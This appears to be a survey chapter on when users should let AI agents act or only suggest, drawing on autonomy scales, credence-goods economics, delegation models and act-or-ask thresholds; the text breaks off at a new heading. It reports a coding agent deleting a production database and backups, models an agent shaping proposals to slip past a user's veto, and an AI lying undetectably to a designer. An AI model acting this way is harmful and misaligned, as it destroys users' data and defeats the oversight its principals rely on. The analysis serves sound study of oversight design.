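# Delegating decisions to AI agents when people can or cannot check the results

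## Suggesting, acting and checking

A service agent is software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, with some freedom in how it does them. It may book a flight, fill in a tax form, fix a fault in a program or collect sources for a report. Most service agents today run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The person the agent works for is the user. Economists who study delegation call this person the principal.

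A user can delegate a task to an agent with or without delegating the decisions in it. A suggest-only agent makes proposals and leaves every decision and action to the user, while an autonomous agent decides and acts without asking first. Which serves the user better depends a good deal on whether the user can tell a good result from a bad one. Most people can do this for a travel itinerary but not for a mechanic's diagnosis.

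*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unasked, sorts what an agent can do at any moment into four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user is free to reject. Acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something in the outside world. The survey distinguishes initiative from autonomy, since an agent can volunteer advice without ever acting on it, or complete an explicitly requested job on its own. Under this scheme, the system must verify that it has permission to act and never guess, even if the user has accepted many of its earlier suggestions.

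### From suggestion to silent action

Several steps lie between the suggest-only agent and the one that acts entirely alone. For a flight booking they look like this:

1. Suggest: the agent lists three flights, and the user picks one and books it.
2. Act after approval: the agent chooses a flight, fills in the passenger's details and shows an approval prompt, which is a request that the user allow this one action.
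3. Act unless the user vetoes: the agent announces that it will book the flight at six o'clock, and does so if no objection arrives.
4. Act and report: the agent books the flight and forwards the confirmation.
5. Act silently: the agent books the flight, and the user finds out from the bank statement, if at all.

The biggest change comes when an agent no longer needs the user's approval and proceeds unless the user vetoes the action. If the user is asleep or busy, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while one that is subject only to a veto goes ahead. If an agent acts first and reports afterward, the user can examine only what it has already done.

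The ladder comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how to split the remote control of undersea vehicles between an operator at the surface and a computer. At the time, human divers were near the limits of safe depth, and robots that could work alone did not exist. Their scale had ten levels, which the five steps above condense. Several levels concerned only whether the computer tells the operator what it did always, on request, or only if it decides the operator should know.

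A newer scale describes the user instead of the machine. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles for the user and illustrates them all with the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same for all five roles.

As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on demand or completes a line of code. As a collaborator, the user agrees on a plan with the agent and shares the work, perhaps delegating the reading and keeping the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work, stopping to ask for preferences or expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes, but only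 by message, and cannot take over. The agent contacts an approver when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. The approver might also confirm a report format that the agent has already chosen. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

These roles do not correspond exactly to the steps of the ladder, because a step describes a single action, while a role covers a whole job that may contain hundreds of actions. An agent whose user is an approver takes most actions without asking and waits for approval on a few, so it sits on two or more steps at once. Which actions require approval therefore matters as much as the user's role, but Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to recognise which of its actions are consequential. They also worry that users may stop reading and approve everything.

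Their main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They define autonomy as how far the developers intended the agent to work without the user's involvement. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot of autonomy on a narrow, simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

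Separating autonomy from capability seems right as a matter of definition, and it means a developer cannot present an unsupervised agent as the inevitable result of a better model. In practice the two are harder to separate. Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level of autonomy through an "assisted evaluation", which runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and assigns the level based on the help it needed. A more capable agent needs less help, so it would be rated more autonomous even if its developers had built it to ask the user at every step. It is fairer to say that capability limits how much autonomy makes sense, and that developers choose freely below that limit. Their choice should depend as much on whether the user can check the results as on capability.

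### What makes a result checkable

A proposal or a result is checkable if the user can establish its quality without too much effort or expense. That depends on when a check is possible, how much effort and money it takes, and who does it.

Asking a user to approve an agent's action helps most when the user can judge the result beforehand. A flight's price and dates are visible before anyone pays. But a guest learns whether a hotel room is quiet only on the first night, and a client may never learn whether a lawyer's letter was the best one to send. An approval prompt for the hotel room lets the user catch a wrong date or an absurd price, but the user can only guess about noise. The agent's design also affects how much users can check. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes how work in the background, over many steps, gives users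 fewer chances to see what is happening. An agent can then build later steps on an early mistake that nobody has noticed.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines a task's verifiability as the relative difficulty and cost of validating its outcome. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are easy to validate because a computer can check them, so the user need not trust the agent. Open-ended research is hard to validate and calls for either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, grades verifiability in three levels: high if the check is objective and a machine could run it, medium if it takes effort, and low if it takes deep expertise or rests on subjective judgement. How much checking is reasonable also depends on the stakes, so an hour makes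 sense for a mortgage but not for a grocery order.

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) lists four options for checking delegated work. The person who delegates can check the work themselves, have a third party check it, leave the checking to the agent that did the work, or skip the check. This choice can determine whether a result can be checked at all. For example, an accountant may need only an hour to check a tax return that its owner can't understand. Leaving the check to the agent takes no effort from the user, but the user must then trust the agent both to do the work and to check it.

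Matters of taste need separate treatment. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, where success depends on preference and the person delegating has to supply the standard. *HAIF* gives subjective tasks the same low grade as tasks that need deep expertise. For the choice between suggesting and acting, however, the two are nearly opposites, because the user is the best available judge of a logo but a poor judge of a tax deduction.

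### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists arrived at a similar classification by asking what buyers know. Phillip Nelson drew the first distinction in 1970 and restated it in *Advertising as Information* (1974) with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality, which the buyer can determine by inspecting it before buying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, which the buyer discovers afterwards. Shoppers can keep a dress seller honest by checking the description against the dress before they pay. Their main power against bad tuna is to choose another brand next time, which works only for things people buy repeatedly.

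In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the concept of credence qualities. *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023) quotes their definition of these as qualities that have value but "cannot be evaluated in normal use", and that take further, costly information to assess. Darby and Karni's example is the removal of an appendix, which is the right treatment only if the organ was diseased. A patient who feels well afterwards still doesn't know whether it was.

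Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, discuss the example of a car repair. The customer can see whether the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. The garage may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needed (overtreatment), or do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one (overcharging).

Suppose the customer pays only if the car works, and cannot see what the mechanic does. A dishonest mechanic will then overcharge by billing for an expensive job without doing it, because doing it would cost more and bring in no extra money. If the customer follows common advice and asks for the replaced part, the mechanic can no longer bill for work that never happened, but may instead replace a part that was sound. Only a customer who can examine the old part and recognise a defect can prevent this too.

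An agent's activity log can show what the agent did but not whether that was the right thing to do, just as an old part left in the boot of a car can show that a mechanic replaced it but not that it needed replacing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's paper with Matthias Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), distinguishes between not knowing what was done and not knowing whether it was right, and counts the provision of software among the prime examples of a credence good.

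A buyer's knowledge seems to matter. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors may differ from other patients in health as well as in knowledge, so the figure is only suggestive. The comparison with software is also limited, because a mechanic profits from an unnecessary repair, while a service agent may have nothing to gain from a bad proposal. But an honest mistake is just as hard for the user to see. Experiments on credence goods have since measured what happens when buyers cannot judge quality.

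### Checking and undoing

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects with little effort or expense. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility separately from checkability, though people easily confuse the two because both make delegation feel safe. Their examples of irreversible actions are making a financial trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider. Their examples of reversible actions include drafting an email and flagging a database entry.

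An action can be easy to check but hard to undo, or the other way round. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who delegated everyday tasks to an agent, including an email to a professor. A student can read such an email in seconds before it is sent but cannot recall it afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a more serious case, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. The loss was easy to see but hard to repair, and a report afterwards was of little use.

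Actions that are easy to undo but hard to check attract less attention. If an agent files ten years of receipts under the wrong headings, the user can restore the old folders in a minute, but may never notice the mistake. Being able to undo an action helps only people who know something needs undoing, so it offers much less protection when results are hard to check.

Three everyday tasks differ in how fully the user can check them, so a suggestion or an action means something different for the user in each task.

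| Task | Can the user check? | The agent suggests | The agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | Yes: price, dates and airports, in a minute, before payment | The user compares offers and makes an informed choice | A wrong date is plain from the confirmation, but changing it may cost the whole fare |
| Tax return | In part: the user can match the income figures, but needs an adviser to judge the deductions | The user signs a return and understands some of it | An error may surface in an audit years later, or never; an amended return can often correct it |
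| Car repair | Hardly: the user sees that the car runs, not whether it needed the work | The user accepts or refuses a repair on the agent's word | The user receives a working car and a bill |

A suggest-only agent gives the user real control over the flight decision, but takes a few minutes of their time. The user still makes the decision about the car repair, but has little to base it on.

A common response is to delegate less where checking is harder, and *HAIF* makes this a rule. It gives an agent the most autonomy on well-defined, easily verified tasks where errors do little harm and the agent has a long record. Tasks that are hard to verify get the lowest tier of autonomy however good the record, and become "AI-restricted" if an error could have grave consequences. The rule is cautious, but an agent can gain autonomy only on evidence from earlier work, and that evidence is hard to collect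 where nobody can tell good work from bad.

There are also reasons to doubt the rule. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected agents to be most useful where the user lacks the knowledge, skill or speed to do the task, and the user often cannot check those tasks either. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a user's involvement can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. A person who must decide without being able to judge may accept bad proposals, reject good ones, or stop reviewing them. It is therefore an empirical question whether users who cannot check the results do better by keeping the decision or by letting the agent act, and what kind of oversight would improve on both.

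## Theory of advice and authority when the agent knows more

Economists modelled the choice between taking advice and handing over the decision long before service agents existed. Their examples were boards and managers, or ministers and civil servants, where one side knows more and wants something slightly different. A service agent can fit this description if, for example, its supplier earns a commission. The models apply as long as the agent's choices consistently lean in one direction, even if the software does not want anything in a human sense.

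### Why unchecked advice turns vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of advice. A sender who knows a fact sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message does not itself change either party's payoff, and the receiver cannot verify it.

In the usual worked example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Suppose it is the amount of insurance cover a household needs, where 1 is the most any household could need. The user's loss is the square of the gap between the cover bought and the cover needed. The agent's loss has the same form, but it is smallest when the household buys b more than it needs, where b is the agent's bias. If b is 0.1 and the household needs 0.4, the agent's loss is smallest when the household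 buys 0.5. The agent knows how much cover the household needs. The user doesn't, but does know the agent's bias.

A user who decides alone does best to buy 0.5, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the user instead asked the agent for a figure and subtracted 0.1, the agent would do best to overstate the need by 0.2. If the user then subtracted 0.2, the agent would do best to overstate by 0.3, and so on, so the user can't believe any exact figure. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing what it does, the sender (here the agent) divides the range into intervals and reports only which one contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

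At b = 0.1, the agent can credibly use two grades. "Low" means the need is below 0.3, and the user buys 0.15. "High" means the need is above 0.3, and the user buys 0.65. If the need is exactly 0.3, the agent wants the user to buy 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by choosing one grade over the other. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so the agent is least precise about high needs, where its bias gives the user the most reason to doubt it.

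With N grades, the user's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. N grades are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, so a larger bias allows fewer grades. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven, while a bias of 0.1 allows only two, with a loss of about 0.031. At 0.25 or above, the agent cannot credibly convey any information. These are the best cases, because there is always an equilibrium in which the user ignores the agent.

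### Handing over the decision

If the user delegates instead, the agent buys b too much every time, and the loss is b². At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.01, about a third of the loss from unchecked advice and an eighth of the loss from deciding alone. At b = 0.3 the loss from delegating is 0.09, slightly more than the loss from deciding alone. Delegating and deciding alone give equal losses when b is about 0.289.

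Surprisingly, a user can do worse by keeping the final say. Delegation uses everything the agent knows but incurs a fixed loss from the agent's bias, while advice removes the bias on average but loses most of the information. With two grades, the second term of the formula already equals b², the loss from delegating, so in this version of the model delegating beats advice whenever advice is informative at all.

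In 2002, the economist Wouter Dessein proved the more general result that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to the user's uncertainty. If an agent has a bias of 0.15, delegating gives an expected loss of 0.0225. A user who knows nothing about the need should delegate, since deciding alone gives an expected loss of 0.083. A user who already knows that the need is below 0.5 should decide alone, since that reduces the expected loss to 0.021. The case for delegating is therefore strongest for the users who know least, who are often the ones who cannot check. This conflicts with *HAIF*'s rule of delegating less where checking is harder, although the rule makes more sense if the bias is large or unknown.

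Delegation can also be partial. According to Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Bengt Holmström framed the problem in the late 1970s as choosing which actions to leave open to the agent. In the insurance example, the best restriction is a ceiling at 1 − b. An agent with a bias of 0.3 may then buy any cover up to 0.7. It still overbuys by 0.3 when the need is below 0.4, but for all higher needs it buys 0.7, which is the average of those needs. The expected loss falls from b² to b² − 4b³/3, or from 0.09 to 0.054. The ceiling therefore makes it worthwhile to delegate to an agent that would otherwise do worse than no agent at all.

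The losses for four levels of bias are:

| Bias | Decide alone | Unchecked advice | Delegate fully | Delegate with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

These figures assume that the agent is strategic, and language models may not be. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender, with biases of up to 0.12, and collected 39,569 messages. Under ordinary prompts, the models mostly gave the true number plus their bias instead of a grade. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Prompting the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The reasoning models could play the equilibrium, but only when a prompt gave the number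 of intervals that the theory predicts. They then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages.

Advice of this kind is better than the theory predicts, but only for a user who knows the bias and can subtract it. A user who takes the stated number at face value overbuys by b and loses b², the same as if the agent had made the purchase.

### When advice does as well as delegation

The advantage of delegating depends on two assumptions that do not hold in many real tasks. One is that the agent already has its information. Deimen and Szalay (2017) model an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert with the authority to decide gathers information that serves its own preferred action. An expert who can only advise knows that the decision-maker will discount such self-serving research, so in some settings it gathers information that is equally useful to both. In those settings, the decision-maker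 does better by asking for advice than by delegating.

The other assumption is that the decision is a matter of degree, such as how much to buy, where any bias gives the user a reason to adjust the agent's figure. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) contrasts this with a choice between a few distinct options, where a user may be content to follow a slightly biased recommendation. Advice can then lead to the same result as delegation. The two sides may still settle into the equilibrium where the user ignores the agent, which cannot happen once the user delegates the decision.

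Xu's own model of yes-or-no decisions gives an exact condition for delegating. An algorithm makes a public prediction, and the principal can act on it or pass the case to a person who has private information and different preferences. Delegating to that person is strictly better only if the principal would always make the same decision as the person after seeing the same private information. Suppose one party would cancel a trip if the chance of a storm were above 40% and the other if it were above 50%. They disagree only when the chance is between the two. If the private information always moves the estimate to 20% or 80%, the difference in preferences does no harm. If the information moves the estimate to 45%, the difference may do harm. The better-informed party in Xu's model is a human, but the condition concerns information and preferences, so it would apply equally to software.

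### Adding a check

None of these models includes a way for the user to find out whether the agent is right. To add one to the insurance example, suppose the user can learn the true need at a cost c, measured in the same units as the losses, and then buys exactly the right cover. The total loss from checked advice is then c, so it is the best option whenever c is smaller than the loss from every other option.

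At a bias of b = 0.1, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.01, or about 0.009 if the user could impose a ceiling instead. At b = 0.3, checking is worthwhile at a cost of up to 0.083 for a user who would otherwise decide alone. A user with a nearly unbiased agent therefore has little reason to check even when the cost is fairly low, while a large bias can make checking worthwhile even when the cost is high. If checking costs more than every alternative, the user must choose between delegating and deciding alone, and limiting the agent to suggestions gains nothing in this model.

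The extension is crude because it assumes that checks are perfect and lets the user choose only whether to check, not how thoroughly. It also omits a reason to use an agent. A user who could discover the true need unaided for the same c would not need the advice. An agent helps when a proposal is easier to check than to produce, as with a mathematical proof or a flight that matches the user's dates.

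### What a veto is worth

An approval prompt gives the user less power than advice does, because the user can only accept the proposal or refuse it and keep things as they are, rather than choose any action. Dessein also studied this kind of veto and found that keeping it usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

The insurance example shows how a veto can backfire. Suppose the household already has cover of 0.5, and the agent, with a bias of 0.1, may propose a change. If the need is 0.5, the agent would like 0.6. But proposing 0.6 would reveal that the need is only 0.5, and the user would refuse. Somewhat larger increases also fail. If the user were willing to accept 0.75, the agent would propose it even when the need was 0.55, and the user would do better to refuse.

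In equilibrium, the agent leaves the policy alone if the need is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the need is between 0.6 and 0.8, it proposes 0.9, the smallest increase that the user will accept. It proposes the policy it prefers only outside those ranges. The user avoids some small excesses but accepts some large ones. The expected loss is about 0.015, which is 50% more than from delegating outright but half the loss from free advice.

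The harm comes entirely from the agent tailoring its proposals to get past the user. If the agent always proposed the cover it preferred, much as the language models reported the truth plus their bias, the veto would be a small improvement, with a loss of about 0.009. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that the veto also beats delegation, at any level of disagreement the model allows, if the prospect of refusal leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals it would otherwise have carried out and such proposals are common enough. Whether approval prompts help therefore depends partly on whether agents learn from refusals to stop proposing bad actions or to present them more persuasively.

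### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board may have the right to reject any plan, but if the directors know only what the managers have told them about it, the managers have real authority.

In their model, the principal and the agent each look into a set of possible projects. The principal finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal's favourite project goes ahead, the principal gains B. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gains αB on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. An informed principal picks their own favourite. An uninformed principal "rubber-stamps" the agent's proposal, because it is probably decent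 and a blind choice could be disastrous. Leaving aside the cost of looking into the projects, a principal with formal authority expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

and a principal who has given it away expects

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

Subtracting the second from the first gives Ee(1 − α)B, which is what the right to decide is worth if both sides put in the same effort either way. As Aghion and Tirole put it, authority "makes a difference only when both parties are informed". In this model, the value of the right to decide rises in direct proportion to the user's ability to check. If the user can judge one proposal in ten, the agent finds a good option nine times in ten, and α is 0.8, the right to decide is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.8% of B. It is worth 9% of B if the user can judge half of the proposals, and nothing if the user can judge none.

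Several things increase the agent's real authority while the principal keeps the formal right to decide. A principal with many subordinates to supervise learns less about each proposal and approves more that are not in the principal's interest. Urgency has the same effect, because investigating a project delays its returns. The shorter a project's useful life, the more cursory the investigation. A person who supervises several coding agents at once, each idle until its prompt is answered, could easily face both conditions.

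Aghion and Tirole also find that a principal may give away formal authority to encourage initiative, because an agent that fears being overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. This argument seems weaker for software. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that designers can, at least in principle, build reward functions that prevent shirking. If an agent searches equally hard whether or not the user may overrule it, the remaining reasons to delegate are to save the user's time and to avoid the loss of information that occurs when the agent advises instead of deciding.

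Two further details of the model help users who know little. First, Aghion and Tirole separate hard information, which the other side can verify at no cost, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. Even an uninformed principal can use the right to refuse to get information, by withholding approval until the agent supplies hard evidence that rules out the harmful options. Second, they describe "contingent delegation", in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later at some cost. The principal then intervenes only when the loss is larger than the cost of reversal. This corresponds to an AI agent that acts first and reports afterwards, and it protects only users who notice the loss.

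### Tool AI and agent AI

A prominent dispute in AI safety concerned the same question. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could avoid much of the danger of misaligned AI by building tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it, while the driver decides whether to follow it. A very capable AI could likewise calculate the best plan and show its reasoning without carrying the plan out.

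Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in 2016 that tools of this kind would lose out to agents. Having a person approve each step is slow and expensive, so competitors have a reason to remove that person. Branwen also argued that agents would become more capable, because a system that chooses its own experiments, data and calculations learns more than one that only answers questions.

Branwen's reply is mostly about whether people would keep using tools. Aghion and Tirole's model raises a problem that remains even if everyone does. A person who cannot assess the plan has the right to decide but not much control. The driver with a map is a favourable case, since most drivers would notice a route that led into a lake. But few could tell whether another road would have saved five minutes, and on that question the software has real authority.

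Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the same distinction to companies that buy AI for decision support. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still approve every decision. Managers also cannot change the values the vendor trained into the system, so the vendor's training limits the options they can choose from.

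Accurate advice can still be unhelpful. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI consultant that can only talk, while the user takes or vetoes every action. If its designers reward the consultant for seeming helpful at the time, it may emphasize surprising facts about an option over representative ones. In the paper's numerical example, every statement is true, but a fully rational user gains nothing from the advice.

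Part of Karnofsky's argument survives, because limiting an agent to suggestions protects the user against serious misalignment. In the insurance model, a user who discounts advice correctly never does worse on average than by deciding alone, however biased the agent is. Under full delegation, an agent with a bias of 0.5 gives the user a loss of 0.25, three times the loss from acting on no information at all. Limiting the agent to suggestions does reduce accuracy when the agent is nearly aligned. The protection also depends on the user's scepticism, so a user who approves every suggestion loses it.

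### When the bias is unknown

So far the user has known exactly how the agent's aims differ from their own. With AI, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". This uncertainty raises the expected loss from delegation, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. If an agent has a bias of 0.05 nine times in ten and a bias of 1 the tenth time, the average loss from delegating to it is 0.102, which is worse than deciding alone.

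*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an extreme form of the problem, in which an AI's goal is either to help or to do harm and nobody can tell which. A designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient correctly is worth 1, treating one wrongly is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer gives the AI a patient characteristic that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how that characteristic relates to the need for treatment.

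In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the smaller group again contains all the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in that group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designer knows, and comparing it with established data cannot expose the lie. The designer treats the entire larger group and loses 0.6 per patient.

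The designer can control how many patients the AI is able to affect by restricting what it sees. If 25% of people need treatment and the AI sees only a characteristic that separates 1% of the population from the rest, no believable report can persuade the designer to treat the other 99%, because at most about a quarter of that group could need it. The AI can therefore harm at most 1% of the population, though most of the possible benefit is lost too. Like the ceiling on insurance cover, this restriction works without the designer checking any recommendations.

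### Delegating everything or one kind of decision

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI is aligned enough to delegate to, given that the user is unsure of both its beliefs and its values. Their answer depends heavily on how much the user delegates.

If an agent has the user's values and differs only in what it believes, the user should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it if and only if the user totally trusts it, a result credited to Dorst and colleagues (2021). Total trust means that, for any quantity and any threshold, if the user learned that the agent expects the quantity to be at least that high, the user would expect so too. An overconfident agent fails this test. For example, if an agent is right only 70% of the time when it says 90%, it would pay 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if it is right and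 nothing otherwise, and the user would lose 0.10 on average.

If the agent's values may also differ from the user's, the condition becomes much stricter. The agent must prefer one act to another whenever the user would prefer it after learning everything about the agent's beliefs and values. A single exception rules out universal delegation. The proof starts from a situation in which the two would disagree about a pair of acts, and constructs a decision in which the choice between those acts matters only in that situation. A user who delegates every decision must delegate this one too, and is worse off as a result.

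Few users need an agent whose preferences match their needs exactly, and few agents could meet that standard. The insurance agent with a bias of 0.1 fails it because it prefers cover of 0.5 for a household that needs 0.4. Using that agent is still the best way to buy insurance for a user who cannot check the results.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the agent shares the user's values but misjudges the chance of rain. The user thinks rain is 50% likely. Someone will offer a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it does not, but the user does not know x in advance. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. It is badly underconfident, because it always rains when the agent says 60% and always stays dry when it says 40%.

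The user should delegate the bet whatever x turns out to be. If x is below 0.4, the agent always accepts, and if x is above 0.6, it always refuses. A user deciding alone would do the same in both cases. Between those values, the agent accepts only when it is going to rain. At x = 0.5, this gains 0.25 on average, while the user alone would expect to gain nothing. Delegation therefore never hurts and sometimes helps, even though the user and agent would still disagree about particular bets. For example, at x = 0.9, a user who heard the agent say 60% would know that rain was certain and want to accept, but the agent would refuse.

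That disagreement also shows what the user loses by delegating, because a user who heard the agent's estimate before placing the bet would win every time it rained, at any price. Advice is therefore better than delegation here, the reverse of the insurance example. The insurance agent has a reason to distort what it knows, so asking it for advice loses information. The rain agent has no such reason, and an informed user can correct its error. Whether an agent should advise or act depends on which of these faults it has and whether the user knows about it.

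Herrmann and colleagues add a third consideration, which they call reach. An agent may have options that the user lacks. In one of their examples, two people with identical beliefs and values open boxes of uncertain value, but one of them can also reach two especially good boxes. The person with less reach averages about 0.67 per box and the other averages 1.9, so the person with less reach should delegate for any fee smaller than the difference. Greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate, if the extra options include much worse ones, such as manipulating other people.

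Users could in principle learn from experience which decisions to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the user alternates between deciding and delegating, records the payoff each time, and gradually settles on whichever does better. They note that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Trial and error also requires the user to see the payoffs, which buyers of credence goods cannot reliably do.

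## Theory of when an agent should act and when it should ask

An agent with no conflict of interest may still be unsure what its user wants, or whether a planned action will achieve it. It then has to decide whether to act anyway, ask the user, or do nothing.

### A threshold for acting

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out the standard way for an agent to choose between acting and asking. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or filled in the appointment itself.

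Horvitz gave a value to each of the four outcomes that arise when an agent acts or doesn't act and the user does or doesn't want the action. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by p and 1 − p. Not acting has an expected value of the same form. The agent should act when p is above the threshold at which the two expected values are equal. Suppose a wanted action is worth 10, an unwanted one is worth −40, and not acting is worth 0. The expected value of acting is then 10p − 40(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.8.

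The threshold depends on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window bothers a user more when they are concentrating on another task, so the program should be more confident before it opens one. A user in a hurry loses more when the program doesn't help, which lowers the threshold.

If the agent can also ask, it needs two thresholds instead of one. Asking is usually worth less than taking the right action immediately but does less harm than taking the wrong one, so the agent should do nothing when p is low, ask when p is in the middle and act when p is high. If a question lowers the value of the outcome by 1 and the user always answers correctly, the agent in the example should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.975. LookOut let users set both thresholds.

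LookOut could sometimes do part of a task instead of all or none of it. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended that an uncertain agent do less, but do it correctly.

### What a question is worth if the user can miss mistakes

LookOut asked about the user's own wishes, and nobody knows those better than the user. An approval prompt often asks something harder, namely whether a proposal is any good. Suppose the user accepts every right proposal but notices wrong ones only at a detection rate of q. Asking is then worth

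10p − 40(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1.

Asking is worth 40(1 − p)q − 1 more than acting at once, where 40 is the damage from a mistake, 1 − p is the chance of one, and q is the chance that the user notices it. Asking is therefore better only if 40(1 − p)q exceeds 1. If the agent is right nine times in ten, q must be above 0.25. Acting is then worth 5, while asking is worth 6 if the user notices half of the mistakes but only 4.4 if the user notices one in ten.

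If q is zero, asking gains nothing and still costs the interruption. This is true however unsure the agent is and however much damage a mistake would do. The range in which asking is the best of the three options shrinks quickly as the detection rate falls:

| Detection rate | Do nothing if p is below | Ask if p is between | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.975 | 0.975 |
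| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.775 | 0.775 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% or less | 0.80 | never | 0.80 |

An agent should sometimes leave a task alone even when its user cannot check the result. If the user cannot give a useful answer, the agent should go back to using the single threshold of 0.8 to decide whether to act. An agent that is right 70% of the time should ask a user who notices more than half of its mistakes, and should leave the task alone if the user notices fewer.

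When the stakes are high, a weak check can make asking worse than doing nothing. If the agent is right nine times in ten and a wrong action causes a loss of 4,000 instead of 40, acting without asking has an expected loss of 391, so doing nothing is better. Asking is better than acting at almost any detection rate, but it is better than doing nothing only if the user catches more than 98% of mistakes.

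Users also reject good proposals. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a general formula for the value of asking a person who makes both kinds of error. Its only inputs are the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the person responds correctly in each case. In the running example, a user who rejects one good proposal in ten loses another 0.9, so the detection rate needed at p = 0.9 rises from 0.25 to 0.475. A user who rejects a random fifth of all proposals catches a fifth of the mistakes, but asking that user is worth only 3, compared with 5 for letting the agent act.

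This analysis assumes that the agent knows its own p. An agent that is right 90% of the time but estimates 98% will not ask even a user who catches every error, and will earn 5 per task instead of 8. The agent also needs an estimate of q, which experiments on human reviewers have since measured.

### Questions that compete for one person's attention

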